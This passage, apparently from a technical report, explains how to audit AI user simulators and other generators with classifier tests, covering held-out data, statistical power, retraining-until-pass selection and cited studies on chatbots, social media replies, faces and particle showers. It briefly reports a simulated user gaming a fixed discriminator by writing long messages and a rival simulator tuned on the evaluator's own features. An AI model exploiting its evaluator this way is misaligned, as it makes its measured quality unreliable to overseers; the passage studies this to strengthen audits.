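To check whether ordinary human variation could explain the gap, Meshi and colleagues drew two random sets of 300 human conversations with the good recommender and compared them on 11 measures, such as the number of turns and how often the shopper accepted a recommendation. Only the measure of accepted recommendations differed at the 5% level (p = 0.031). Chance alone would produce about one such difference every two times the 11 tests were run. The largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic between the two human sets on any measure was 0.095. This statistic is the biggest difference between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1. On the number of turns alone, the simulators differed from humans by 0.34 to 0.79.

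This comparison used the 11 measures and not the discriminator, so it gives no accuracy to compare with the 0.99. The missing accuracy hardly matters here, because a classifier can separate two random halves of one population only by luck, and 0.99 is far above what luck produces. It would matter a great deal if the discriminator's accuracy on an imitator were 0.54.

### A new discriminator at every round

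In their work on the mental-health chatbot, Zhu and colleagues retrain the discriminator every round and use it both to measure the simulator and to improve it. Each round has the following steps.

1. The current simulator holds a new set of conversations.
2. A new discriminator trains on 1,600 sessions, real and simulated in equal numbers, with all the simulated ones from the current simulator. Another 400 sessions serve to measure its accuracy.
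3. After each of the user's messages, the discriminator estimates the probability that the session is real. A message's reward is the change it causes in the logarithm of the odds.
4. For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives each. The discriminator ranks them, and the best and worst form a pair. Zhu and colleagues keep a pair only if the better message raises the odds and the worse one lowers them.
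5. The simulator trains to prefer the better message in each pair.

The discriminator's accuracy in step 2 is a reasonable fresh measurement of the current simulator, because the discriminator's output has not yet influenced that simulator. After step 5, the same discriminator can't be used to audit the next simulator, which has trained on the discriminator's rankings. Using the same training recipe in every round also makes the accuracies comparable, since a larger training set or a longer run can't cause a change.

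Zhu and colleagues call the fall in the discriminators' accuracy over three rounds dramatic, but accuracy was still well above chance after at least one round. They measured it four times, once for the original simulator and once after each round, and in two of those measurements the discriminators were right 76.5% and 74.0% of the time overall. After only the user's first message, the same two were right 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, which isn't significantly better than chance with 400 sessions. By the 25th turn, they were right 87.4% and 90.1% of the time. A classifier that read only opening messages would therefore have missed a difference that was obvious in a long conversation.

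The four human judges had two minutes for each pair of sessions. They did worse than either discriminator, even though they learned the right answer after each pair. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, then 56%, then 55% over the three rounds. When Zhu and colleagues resampled the judgments 2,000 times, the four simulators kept their original order in only 19.5% of the samples, though the last two versions usually stayed ahead of the first two.

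Zhu and colleagues argue that their method naturally prevents the simulator from exploiting the discriminator, because it creates the pairs only once per round and then discards the discriminator. This limits how far the simulator can move against any one discriminator, but the simulator can still learn that discriminator's mistakes. They explicitly assume that the discriminator's rewards reflect realism and not exploitable artefacts.

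Measures that played no part in the training are better evidence that the simulator improved. One is the share of two-word sequences in a session that are distinct, which is 0.861 for real users. For simulated users it was 0.728 before adversarial training and 0.839, 0.821 and 0.841 after the three rounds. Another is the correlation, across 14 chatbots, between how often each made mistakes with simulated users and with real ones. It was 0.53 at the start and 0.69, 0.82 and 0.78 after the three rounds. With only 14 chatbots, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.93, which is too wide to rank the later rounds. The overall rise is plausible, although it comes from a single training run.

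### Human conversations the imitator never saw

Suppose an imitator has memorised its 2,000 training conversations and replays one at random each time. If the auditor uses those 2,000 as the human sample, both groups contain the same conversations, and the classifier has nothing useful to learn.

The result changes when the auditor uses 2,000 new human conversations, training on 1,000 of them and 1,000 rollouts. About 39% of the test rollouts repeat a conversation from the training rollouts, since 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.39. A classifier that recognises only those repeats and labels everything else "human" is right on all the human conversations and 39% of the rollouts, for an accuracy of about 70%.

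Real imitators seldom memorise so completely, but any imitator fits its training conversations somewhat better than new ones. In the shopping study, Meshi and colleagues used the same human corpus to fine-tune one simulator, to give another its in-context examples, and to train and test the discriminator. This overlap makes the simulators look closer to the human sample, so it can't explain the discriminator's accuracy of 99%. It would have been a serious objection if the accuracy had been 51%.

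The participants in that study held 4.6 conversations each on average. If the auditor sets aside conversations at random, the imitator will have trained on other conversations by most of the same people, and may have learned their habits. The auditor therefore has to set aside all the conversations of some participants before the imitator's training begins. Conversations used only for the training discriminator also count as seen, because they influenced the imitator through the reward.

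Public collections pose a further problem. Meshi and colleagues have released their conversations online, so a developer may later build a simulator on a language model that was trained on them. In that case, holding back part of the collection doesn't protect the auditor. New recordings do, but collecting them costs money.

Researchers on image generation met this problem earlier. In a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, a second network, called the critic, estimates the distance between generated and real images, meaning roughly how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained an independent critic to estimate the distance between the generator's output and a validation set of real data kept out of the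 generator's training. This critic helped to detect overfitting. A generator that memorises its training images gets closer to those images without getting closer to new ones, and a critic trained on the same images can't detect the difference.

### Verdicts that reach the imitator

The simplest way to violate the last condition is to use the audit classifier as a reward. Gul and colleagues' simulated user, for example, learned to satisfy a discriminator by writing long messages. The discriminator's weights never changed, but an auditor who used it after training would have given a perfect score to a simulator with a conspicuous new fault.

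Feedback can also pass through a classifier's features, even if the classifier itself is new. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) found a case of this in *CUEing User Simulators*, which compares several ways of simulating customers. Their own method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a list of instructions that steer a language model to act like the customer in it. They tested it on 483 episodes in which people dealt with an AI agent for airline and retail customer service.

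One of Kantharuban and Mueller's scores for naturalness comes from a classifier that describes each conversation by a fixed list of behavioural features. PPol, a rival simulator, did best on this score by a wide margin, but its developers had used the same features to optimise its prompts. Kantharuban and Mueller call the classifier a biased evaluator for PPol and leave PPol out when they rank the other methods on that score.

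They also had a language model pick out the simulated conversation from a pair. Lower scores are better. A plain model without a persona scored between 0.38 and 0.44, and the judge nearly always recognised it. The table compares PPol and CUE on two of the underlying language models.

| Underlying model | Simulator | Feature classifier (higher is better) | Pairwise judge (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
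| GPT 5.4 Mini | PPol | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | PPol | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.57 | 0.14 |

On Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol's large lead on the feature classifier disappeared when the judge read whole conversations. On GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol won on both measures, so the shared features don't fully explain its advantage there. Because the features are shared, we need a second measure to tell how much of the lead is real.

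An auditor can avoid this by giving the classifier the whole text of the conversation. If the classifier needs summary features, the auditor should choose ones that the developer didn't optimise. To make that choice, the auditor needs the developer to disclose how the imitator was tuned, including any measures used to choose prompts by hand.

### Retraining until a pass

A developer whose imitator fails an audit will usually change and retrain it, then ask for another audit. Even if each audit uses a new classifier, new rollouts and new human conversations, the results still influence which imitator is chosen, because the developer stops after a pass.

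Suppose a developer trains five imitators that all deviate from humans, and the auditor tests each with a power of 0.8. The audit detects all five with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. At least one therefore passes with probability 0.67, and the developer can release that one. A developer who keeps retraining until an imitator passes needs five attempts on average, even if retraining never improves the imitator.

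The figure of 0.67 is for independent audits. If the auditor reuses the same human test conversations, the results tend to agree, because a sample that happens to make one imitator look human will often do the same for the next. The chance of at least one pass then lies between 0.2 and 0.67. But reuse also lets the developer gradually learn what passes on that particular sample.

The usual correction for multiple tests makes it more likely that a deviating imitator passes. To guard against false alarms, it divides the significance level among the five audits, testing each imitator at 0.01 instead of 0.05. That lowers the power of each audit from 0.8 to about 0.56 and raises the chance that at least one of the five deviating imitators passes to about 0.94. The error to guard against here is a missed difference, which takes more power to avoid. To keep the chance of any wrong pass among five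 independent audits at 5%, each needs a power of about 0.99. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 53%, that takes about 4,400 test conversations per audit instead of 1,700.

Choosing the imitator with the lowest measured accuracy has a similar effect. If a classifier's true accuracy is 53% against each of five imitators, and the auditor measures it on 1,000 separate test conversations per imitator, the lowest of the five measurements will average about 51.2%, below the 52.6% threshold for significance. The chosen imitator is no more humanlike than the others, and the expected accuracy in a second audit is still 53%.

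The developer can use as many discriminators as needed to compare versions during development, but the final audit should come after a version is chosen and use human conversations that played no part in the choice. A classifier of a different design is also useful at that stage, because after months of correcting the faults that one kind of network finds, the faults that remain may be the ones that kind misses.

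Holding back human conversations for later audits makes each audit less powerful. Suppose the auditor has 2,000 unseen human conversations and matches them with 2,000 rollouts. A single audit with an even train-test split has 2,000 test conversations and a power of 0.85 to detect a classifier accuracy of 53%. Dividing the human conversations among four audits leaves 500 test conversations in each and lowers the power to 0.38, even before accounting for the weaker classifier that comes from training on a quarter of the data. Passing one of these smaller audits is therefore only weak evidence that the imitator is faithful.

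The auditor should decide in advance how many audits the human data will support and publish every result, because a reader who learns only that the imitator's fifth version passed can't tell whether it improved or passed by chance.

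## What audits of imitators and generators have found

Audits of generators almost always find a difference between generated and real data. This holds for agents in video games, short replies on social media, pictures of faces, and most simulations of particle detectors. In a few audits the classifier's accuracy was near chance, and in several of those the researchers attributed the result to the classifier or the amount of data.

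### Players in video games

Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test*, tested six kinds of classifier as automatic judges of how human players and trained agents navigate a three-dimensional game. The best classifiers distinguished humans from agents with high accuracy, but they were much worse at predicting finer human judgments, such as how far an agent had progressed towards humanlike movement.

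In *Evaluating Navigation Behavior of Agents in Games using Non-Parametric Statistics*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) used a two-sample test that assumes no particular shape for either distribution. They reported that its p-value agreed with human judgments and proposed it as a measure of similarity. But a p-value depends on the sample size as well as on how much the distributions differ. For a classifier with 53% accuracy, the p-value falls from about 0.03 with 1,000 test examples to about one in a billion with 10,000. Comparing agents by p-value makes sense only if every agent has the same number of recordings.

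### Replies on social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) audited nine language models whose parameters are public. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, Llama 3.1, had 70 billion. Each model wrote one-sentence replies to real posts in the style of particular users. There were 20 replies for each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum, and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky.

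For each model and platform, they mixed the model's replies with an equal number of human messages and trained a classifier built on BERT, an older language model. They averaged its accuracy on held-out messages over three training runs. The human messages came from the same pool as the models' style examples and fine-tuning data, which tends to make the models look more human. The human messages also answered different posts than the models did, so a difference in topics may have helped the classifier a little.

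The usual way to make a model imitate someone is to put a description of that person into the prompt. With such descriptions, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform, so the total variation distance between human and simulated replies was at least 0.7, even though each reply was only a sentence long.

Pagan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding one technique at a time. The table shows how each one changed the classifier's accuracy, where lower is more humanlike.

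| Technique | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Describing the user in the prompt | None, or slightly higher |
| Adding ten of the user's earlier replies | 2% to 6% lower |
| Adding the user's most relevant earlier posts | 2% to 10% lower |
| Fine-tuning the model on the training data | Mixed, and higher for some models |
| Choosing the best of 20 candidate replies | Usually 5 to 10 points lower |

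In the last step, a random forest chose the candidate that looked most human on features such as word count, punctuation and sentiment. BERT then classified the chosen replies. The audit classifier was therefore separate from the one that selected the replies, and its accuracy never fell to 50%. Pagan and colleagues summarise the accuracy after all this tuning as 70% to 80%, which means a distance of at least 0.4 to 0.6.

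Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant, were easier to detect than their plain counterparts. The 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than the small ones. None of the nine models is among the strongest of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those. However, GPT-5.6-Sol also rarely passed as natural in the tests by Gul and colleagues.

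The tuning also changed which features the random forest used to recognise simulated replies. Before it, the classifier relied on hashtags and emojis on X. Afterwards, average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms, and a score for toxic language gained importance on X and Reddit. A list of features alone can also mislead. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Apertus, a Swiss model, were among the hardest for BERT to detect, yet they differed from humans on more categories of topic and emotion than most of the other models.

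#### The trade-off with meaning

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each generated reply came in meaning to the one the person wrote. They converted both replies into vectors that represent meaning and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The configurations that were hardest to detect had lower similarity. The median fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. On Bluesky it fell from 0.34 to either 0.28 or 0.26 (the paper gives both figures).

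Two methods were used to choose among 20 candidate replies. On Reddit, the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply had a median similarity to it of 0.36, while the one the random forest rated most humanlike had a median similarity of 0.19. The two methods picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching the meaning of human replies are competing goals for current models.

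Lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean a less faithful imitator. People answer the same post in different ways, so a second person's reply would also score well below 1. A model that always wrote the most typical reply might score higher than that second person, and a classifier would easily detect it. Pagan and colleagues compare the scores of different model configurations with one another, but to interpret the fall from 0.25 to 0.20, an auditor would also need the similarity between two people's replies to the same post. Without that figure, the fall could reflect a loss of relevance or a move towards human variety.

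### Human judges who choose the machine

People are much easier to fool than classifiers. Pagan and colleagues cite earlier work in which human judges took simulated social media discussions for real ones, and they suggest that readers check whether a text is plausible but miss differences in emotion and structure.

Judges sometimes mistake the machine for the human more often than not. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked to a person and a model at the same time and then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona.

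Judges would choose a faithful copy half the time, so this result is evidence of a difference. As with the AUC, the excess over one half is a lower bound on the total variation distance, so that distance is at least 0.23. The model must have done something that judges associate with people, and done it more often than real people do. A one-sided test that checks only whether judges identify the machine more than half the time would report no difference here, so an auditor who uses human judges should plan a two-sided test.

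### Images with less and less detail

Classifiers have long separated generated images from photographs almost perfectly, partly because of faint patterns in the pixels. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, asked whether real and generated images would become indistinguishable without such small errors. They removed detail from both in the same way, by shrinking, cropping, blurring or adding noise, and trained classifiers from scratch at each level of detail.

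One of their datasets was FFHQ, which contains 70,000 photographs of faces. They compared it with 70,000 faces from each of three generators: StyleGAN2 (a generative adversarial network), VD VAE (a variational autoencoder) and LDM (a diffusion model). The table gives the accuracy of the best of three classifiers on 28,000 test images.

| What the classifier received | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
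| Face shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Shrunk to 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Shrunk to 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Shrunk to one pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of facial regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

The generators' errors therefore extend beyond fine texture to the outlines of the faces and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Rafi and colleagues found the same pattern in handwritten digits, in a second collection of faces, and in a comparison of general photographs with the output of four text-to-image models.

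Their summary gives faces shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels as an example where classifiers fail, but in their detailed results accuracy at that size was 58% to 69% on FFHQ, about 90% on the second collection of faces, and 69% to 81% on general photographs. They count 50% to 55% as chance and report no significance test. With 28,000 test images, an accuracy of 50.5% is significant at the 5% level. Accuracy on faces shrunk to a single pixel was 52.6%, more than eight standard errors above chance, so even the rough overall colour of StyleGAN2's faces differs from that of the photographs.

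Rafi and colleagues ran two controls that make their study more convincing than most. They checked that the classifiers could learn faint differences by comparing handwritten digits with copies they had blurred very slightly or altered in another barely visible way. The classifiers told them apart more than 90% of the time. They checked for false alarms by splitting the real digits at random into two groups, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. An auditor of conversations could run both controls, for example by replacing one common word with a synonym in half of the human conversations and checking that the classifier can tell the two halves apart. Because the first control altered every copy, it doesn't show that a classifier would detect a fault in one conversation out of 1,000.

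The blurring results show that the classifiers can miss useful information in the images. On the second collection of faces, one network scored 91.7% with a moderate blur, 93.4% with twice as much blur and 96.2% with three times as much. Blurring discards information, so an ideal classifier could not do better as the blur grew. With about 81,000 test images, sampling noise can't explain a rise of 4.5 points. The network must have missed something in the moderately blurred images, and so must the other two networks, which scored no higher on them.

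The comparison with text-to-image models is also less direct. The real photographs came from ImageNet, a collection for training image classifiers, and Midjourney was not built to reproduce it. Classifiers that saw only one pixel of each image reached 59% to 69% accuracy in that comparison, which may reflect the choice of photographs as much as any fault in the generators. FFHQ is a fairer test because all three generators trained on it.

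### Particle showers

Particle physicists have used the test on generators for several years. A calorimeter is the part of a particle detector that absorbs a particle and records where its energy goes. Geant4, the standard program for simulating the resulting shower of energy, takes about 1.8 seconds per shower in a simple setup, so physicists train generators to imitate its output thousands of times faster. The audit is the same as with human demonstrations, except that a program produces the demonstrations, so the auditor can have as many as computing time allows.

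In *CaloFlow*, Krause and Shih (2021) built such a generator from normalizing flows, networks that learn a reversible map between the data and simple random noise. They compared it with CaloGAN, an earlier generator trained against a discriminator. Each shower consists of the energies in 504 small cells, called voxels. For each of three particle types, they mixed 100,000 Geant4 showers with 100,000 generated ones, trained classifiers on 60% of the mixture and tested them on 20%.

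A plain fully connected network separated CaloGAN's showers from Geant4's with an AUC of 1.000 for all three particles. CaloGAN left some voxels always empty and placed its showers off-centre. For CaloFlow's showers, the same network's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.86. Krause and Shih call this the first time a generative model passed the test, meaning that the classifier's accuracy was well below 100%. By the standard of a two-sample test, CaloFlow clearly failed, because an AUC of 0.86 implies a distance of at least 0.36.

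Later work extended the method to finer detectors. Buckley, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Simulation of Calorimeter Showers with Normalizing Flows*, generated showers of 6,480 and 40,500 voxels. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.84 on the smaller showers and 0.91 to 0.95 on the larger. They describe the smaller showers as good enough to fool the classifier, again because the score was clearly below 1. Another group's diffusion model had scored 0.98 on both. These comparisons show steady progress, but none shows a generator that a good classifier can't detect.

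Krause and Shih took their real showers from CaloFlow's training set, so CaloFlow may look slightly better than it is. Diefenbacher, Eren and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *L2LFlows* by keeping 665,000 Geant4 showers for their classifier tests, separate from the 950,000 they used to develop the generator. Few auditors of human behaviour would have enough data to do the same.

### When the classifier is the reason for a pass

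Krause and Shih also ran classifiers of other designs and gave them the same showers in different forms. The table gives the AUC for Geant4 against CaloFlow, averaged over ten training runs. "Rescaled" means they divided each voxel by the total for its detector layer. The logit scale stretches the differences between very faint voxels.

| Classifier and input | Positrons | Photons | Pions |
|---|---|---|---|
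| Convolutional network, raw voxels | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.519 |
| Dense network, raw voxels | 0.859 | 0.756 | 0.649 |
| Dense network, 41 summary features | 0.795 | 0.727 | 0.888 |
| Dense network, rescaled voxels | 0.870 | 0.796 | 0.755 |
| Convolutional network, rescaled voxels on logit scale | 0.879 | 0.885 | 0.958 |

An auditor who ran only the convolutional network on raw voxels would have concluded that CaloFlow was almost perfect. For pions, its AUC of 0.519 implies a distance of at least 0.019, while the last row implies at least 0.458 for the same showers. The convolutional network was the larger of the two, with 1.26 million parameters against 0.79 million, so its size doesn't explain the gap. Convolutional networks detect patterns that can appear anywhere in an image. Krause and Shih note that showers are sparse and always start at the centre of the detector, which leaves few such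 patterns.

The pion results reveal the weakness without a better network. Krause and Shih computed the 41 summary features from the voxels, so an ideal classifier would do at least as well with the voxels as with the features. The dense network scored only 0.649 with the voxels, against 0.888 with the features. Krause and Shih attribute this to too little training data or too small a network, and suspect that pion showers are harder to learn because they vary so much. Rescaling gives a similar check. The network also received each layer's total energy, so dividing by that total lost no information, and an ideal classifier would have scored the same before and after.

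Buckley and colleagues found the same reversal on their largest showers. The AUC was 0.91 from the 40,500 voxels but 0.94 to 0.95 from summary features, which they attribute to the classifier's limited capacity.

A generator can also pass because there is too little data, as one did in astronomy. Galaxy simulations represent thousands of stars by one heavy "star particle", which astronomers need to turn back into individual stars. *GalaxyFlow* (Lim, Raman and colleagues, 2024) compared two generators for this task, a normalizing flow and one based on an older method called EnBiD, which smears each particle into a cloud. A classifier trained to tell generated stars from the original particles had an AUC of 0.555 for EnBiD and 0.504 for the flow.

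Simple plots showed that EnBiD's stars deviated from the particles near the edges of the region and wherever the density peaked, although both generators look close to perfect by those numbers. Lim and colleagues conclude that the classifier was far from ideal, because it began to overfit very early in training. The simulation had a fixed number of particles, and they couldn't generate more.

That number was about 480,000 in the region they studied, with six measurements per particle. An auditor of simulated users typically has a few thousand human conversations, and a conversation is far more complicated than six measurements. An AUC near 0.5 on such data is weak evidence that the imitator is close to human, unless the auditor has shown that the same classifier can find a known difference with the same amount of data.

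### Irrelevant tells

An audit can also be too strict. Lim and colleagues warn that a classifier could separate a generator's output from real data with 100% accuracy because of a small, physically irrelevant feature, even if the generator is perfectly suitable for its purpose.

Suppose people's phones insert curly apostrophes and the simulated user writes straight ones, but their messages are otherwise identical. Nearly every conversation contains an apostrophe, so a classifier could tell real conversations from simulated ones almost every time. The total variation distance would be close to 1 because the two distributions hardly overlap. But the difference would probably not affect an assistant trained against the simulator.

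Tells cause a second problem because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If two imitators share a perfect tell, a classifier would score 100% on both, even if one otherwise wrote like a person and the other wrote nonsense. A perfect tell can also keep a classifier from learning other cues, as it probably did in the shopping study by Meshi and colleagues, so it can hide faults that matter.

The safest remedy is to repair the imitator. If the developer converts the apostrophes every time the simulated user runs, the audit can test the converted output and still cover everything the assistant will receive. When a repair isn't possible, the auditor has to choose among several ways of ignoring the tell, each of which can also hide a real fault.

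### Coarsening the data

One way is to remove the tell by applying the same transformation to both groups before training the classifier. The transformation cannot increase the total variation distance between the groups, so any difference that remains is real. However, the test no longer covers anything the transformation removed.

Before their main experiments on digits, Rafi and colleagues rounded every image to the precision of an image file. A generator outputs brightness values with more decimal places than a file can store, and a classifier could use those decimals to identify generated images. They removed this difference because no one would see it in a saved image. Krause and Shih tested whether their classifiers were relying on an energy cutoff in CaloFlow, which sets all energies below 10 keV to zero. They applied the same cut to the Geant4 and CaloGAN showers and found that it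 made no difference to the classifiers' results.

Stronger transformations involve a judgment about which differences matter. Krause and Shih doubt that the high scores on the logit scale reflect physically meaningful differences, because that scale magnifies voxels too faint to affect most analyses. But they add that the importance of low-energy voxels depends on what a physicist wants to measure. Differences that only help identify the generator in one study would therefore be serious errors in another.

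For conversations, the auditor could convert every message to lower case to remove a harmless difference in capitalisation. But if 2% of human users type in capitals when they are angry and the simulated user never does, the conversion would also hide that difference, which the full text would reveal in a large enough sample. An assistant trained against that simulator would not encounter users who type in capitals when angry until after release.

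Running the audit on both versions reduces this problem. If the classifier reaches 100% accuracy on the full text and 50% on the lower-case text, capital letters probably explain the gap, and the auditor can read the conversations to see how their use differs. The auditor can also test whether the difference matters by giving the assistant the same messages with and without the original capitals and comparing its replies. A series of transformations, like the shrinking faces, can narrow down the cause further.

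### Density-ratio weights

A classifier's individual scores contain more information than its accuracy. Let D be the probability that an ideal classifier, trained on balanced data, gives to the label "human" for a particular conversation. Then

w = D / (1 − D)

is the density ratio: how many times more often humans produce that conversation than the imitator does. In the earlier example, 30% of humans and 50% of simulated users say thank you. A conversation with thanks has w = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and one without has w = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4.

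The total variation distance is the average, over all rollouts, of how far w falls below 1. In the example, w is 0.4 below 1 for half of the rollouts and isn't below 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.2, as before.

The distribution of the weights shows what kind of difference lies behind an accuracy figure. Consider two imitators that an ideal classifier detects with 55% accuracy, a distance of 0.1:

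- The first imitator's habits are slightly off everywhere. Half of its rollouts have a weight of 0.8 and half have 1.2.
- The second imitator is an exact copy in 90% of its rollouts, which have a weight of about 1.1. In the other 10% it does things that no human does, and those have a weight of 0.

Most developers would worry far more about the second one. A histogram of the weights distinguishes the two, and reading the rollouts with the lowest weights shows what went wrong. A very high weight on a human conversation marks something that people do and the imitator rarely does.

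The weights are computed from the classifier's probabilities, so those probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning adjusted so that a score of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Krause and Shih calibrated theirs on a separate validation set before computing their results. Calibration can't correct for differences the classifier never learned, so if the classifier missed the second imitator's deviations, all of the weights will be close to 1.

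Physicists also use the weights to correct a generator, by counting each generated example w times. This fails when there is a perfect tell, because every generated example then gets a weight of 0. Krause and Shih describe researchers who wanted to reweight showers from a strong generator, but whose classifier separated them perfectly from Geant4's. The researchers had to stop training the classifier after a single pass through the data to keep it from being too accurate. This gave usable weights, but a classifier stopped early misses subtle differences as well as the tell, so a histogram from it is poor evidence that an imitator is close to human.

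### Comparing generators with each other

Lim and colleagues dropped the comparison between real and generated data and ranked the generators instead. Their multi-model classifier test has four steps.

1. They split the star particles into two halves of 241,206 and trained both generators on the first half.
2. Each generator produced about 48 million stars, 200 for every particle in that half.
3. They trained a classifier to tell which generator a star came from. Generated stars are cheap, so this classifier had plenty of data.
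4. They gave the classifier the second half of the real particles and averaged the logarithm of the probability that it assigned to each generator. The generator with the higher average is closer to the real data.

The classifier couldn't separate the two generators well, with an AUC of 0.577. On the real particles, its average log-probability was −0.683 for the flow and −0.724 for EnBiD, with an uncertainty of 0.003 for each over ten repetitions. Assigning 50% to each generator would give −0.693. The difference of 0.041 means a typical real particle is about 4% more probable under the flow than under EnBiD. This advantage is small per particle but very clear over 241,206 particles, and it agrees with the plots that the earlier test contradicted.

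This approach suits simulated users because the auditor can train the classifier entirely on rollouts and save every human conversation for scoring. The score can also keep falling as an imitator gets worse, even after accuracy has reached 100%, so it can rank two imitators that a classifier separates perfectly from humans.

The main drawback, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test can't measure absolute quality. The winner may still be a bad imitator, and faults that both imitators share don't affect the result. They add that their type of network is slow to learn very fine patterns, so the ranking can also depend on the classifier.

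The ranking is also unaffected only by tells that all the imitators share. If one simulated user writes straight apostrophes and the other writes curly ones, as humans do, the classifier will learn to separate them by apostrophe. It will then assign every human conversation to the second simulated user, however poorly that one imitates humans in other ways.

This test can barely detect rare deviations. Suppose one imitator is a perfect copy of humans, and the other is identical except that in one of every 1,000 rollouts it does something no human does. The classifier scores only human conversations, and none of them contains the deviation. An ideal classifier would give each conversation a probability of 0.50025 of coming from the perfect copy and 0.49975 of coming from the other imitator. No network trained on real data could estimate probabilities that precisely, so the two imitators would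 appear equal on this test.

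## What a failed detection says about closeness to humans

When an audit finds no difference, the imitator may be very close to humans, or the audit may have been too weak to detect how it differs. To weigh these explanations, the auditor has to estimate how often the same audit would miss a real deviation.

### How much evidence a pass provides

Suppose the auditor considers only two possibilities. Either the simulated user copies humans perfectly, or it has one particular deviation. A perfect copy passes the audit with probability 1 − α, and a deviating imitator passes with probability 1 − power. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the perfect copy by

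weight of a pass = (1 − α) / (1 − power).

A failed detection multiplies the odds that the copy is perfect, rather than deviating in the way tested for, by (1 − α)/(1 − power). With α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8, that factor is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, which raises the probability of a perfect copy from 50% to 83% for an auditor who began with even odds. But if the deviation occurs once in a million conversations and the auditor has 10,000 rollouts, no test has a power above 0.06. The factor is then at most 0.95/0.94, or about 1.01, and the probability rises from 50% to at most 50.3%.

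The table shows how much evidence a pass provides in an audit with 1,000 test conversations and α = 0.05. The first column is the accuracy the classifier would have if the deviation existed.

| True accuracy | Power | Weight of a pass | Probability of a perfect copy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.16 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 52% | 0.35 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 53% | 0.60 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 55% | 0.94 | 15 | 94% |

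The classifier's measured accuracy is more informative than a pass alone. If the classifier labels exactly 500 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, that result is 6.1 times as probable under a true accuracy of 50% as under 53%. The imitator also passes if the classifier labels 525 correctly, because significance requires 527. But that result is 3.3 times as probable under 53% as under 50%, so it is evidence that the imitator deviates from humans.

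Confidence after a pass should also depend on the starting odds. An auditor who first gave the imitator a 10% chance of being faithful should raise this to about 35% after a pass with a weight of 4.75. Because no one expects a language model to match people exactly, "perfect copy" has to mean one whose differences from people are too small to matter.

Real audits involve more than two possibilities. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the imitator is faithful, has a common fault that the audit detects with power 0.8, or has a rare fault that it detects with power 0.06. If the imitator passes, the probabilities become about 45%, 10% and 45%, respectively. The pass makes the common fault much less likely but leaves the rare one about as likely as faithfulness.

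The power is uncertain because it depends on whether the classifier can learn the deviation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can, which gives a power of 0.8, and a 50% chance that it can't, in which case the power is just the 5% false alarm rate. The average power is then 0.425, and the weight of a pass falls from 4.75 to 1.65. Repeating the audit with new conversations and the same kind of classifier helps little, and switching to a different kind would help more. With the same kind, two passes have a combined weight of 1.9, and no number of passes can bring it above 2, because a classifier that can't learn the deviation will miss it nearly every time. An auditor who started from even odds can never become more than 67% confident that the deviation is absent.

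Selection also lowers the weight of a pass. In the earlier example, a developer trained five deviating imitators, each audited with a power of 0.8, and the probability that at least one passed was 0.67. Five faithful imitators would almost certainly produce at least one pass. If the auditor learns only that at least one of the five passed, the weight is about 1/0.67, or 1.5.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

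A classifier's true accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, and the bound is exact if the classifier is ideal, as Michel and Näf note. For an upper bound, the auditor also has to know how far the trained classifier falls short of the ideal one. If the trained classifier's accuracy is a above 50% and the ideal classifier's is at most s higher than that, the distance is at most 2(a + s). With a true accuracy of 50%, a shortfall of 5 percentage points allows a distance of up to 0.1. A shortfall of 50 points allows a distance of 1, and the auditor can't rule that out from the test conversations alone.

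Chen and Lei give a similar result for the AUC. The trained classifier's AUC falls short of the best possible AUC by at most twice the average error in its density ratio estimates. This explains why a better classifier gives a more informative audit. But an auditor can't calculate that error without knowing the true ratios, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

If accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, or if a simpler input gives a better result, the classifier is well short of its limit. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence that it has reached that limit, since a network that can't represent the relevant pattern will also stop improving.

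### An imitator that replays recordings

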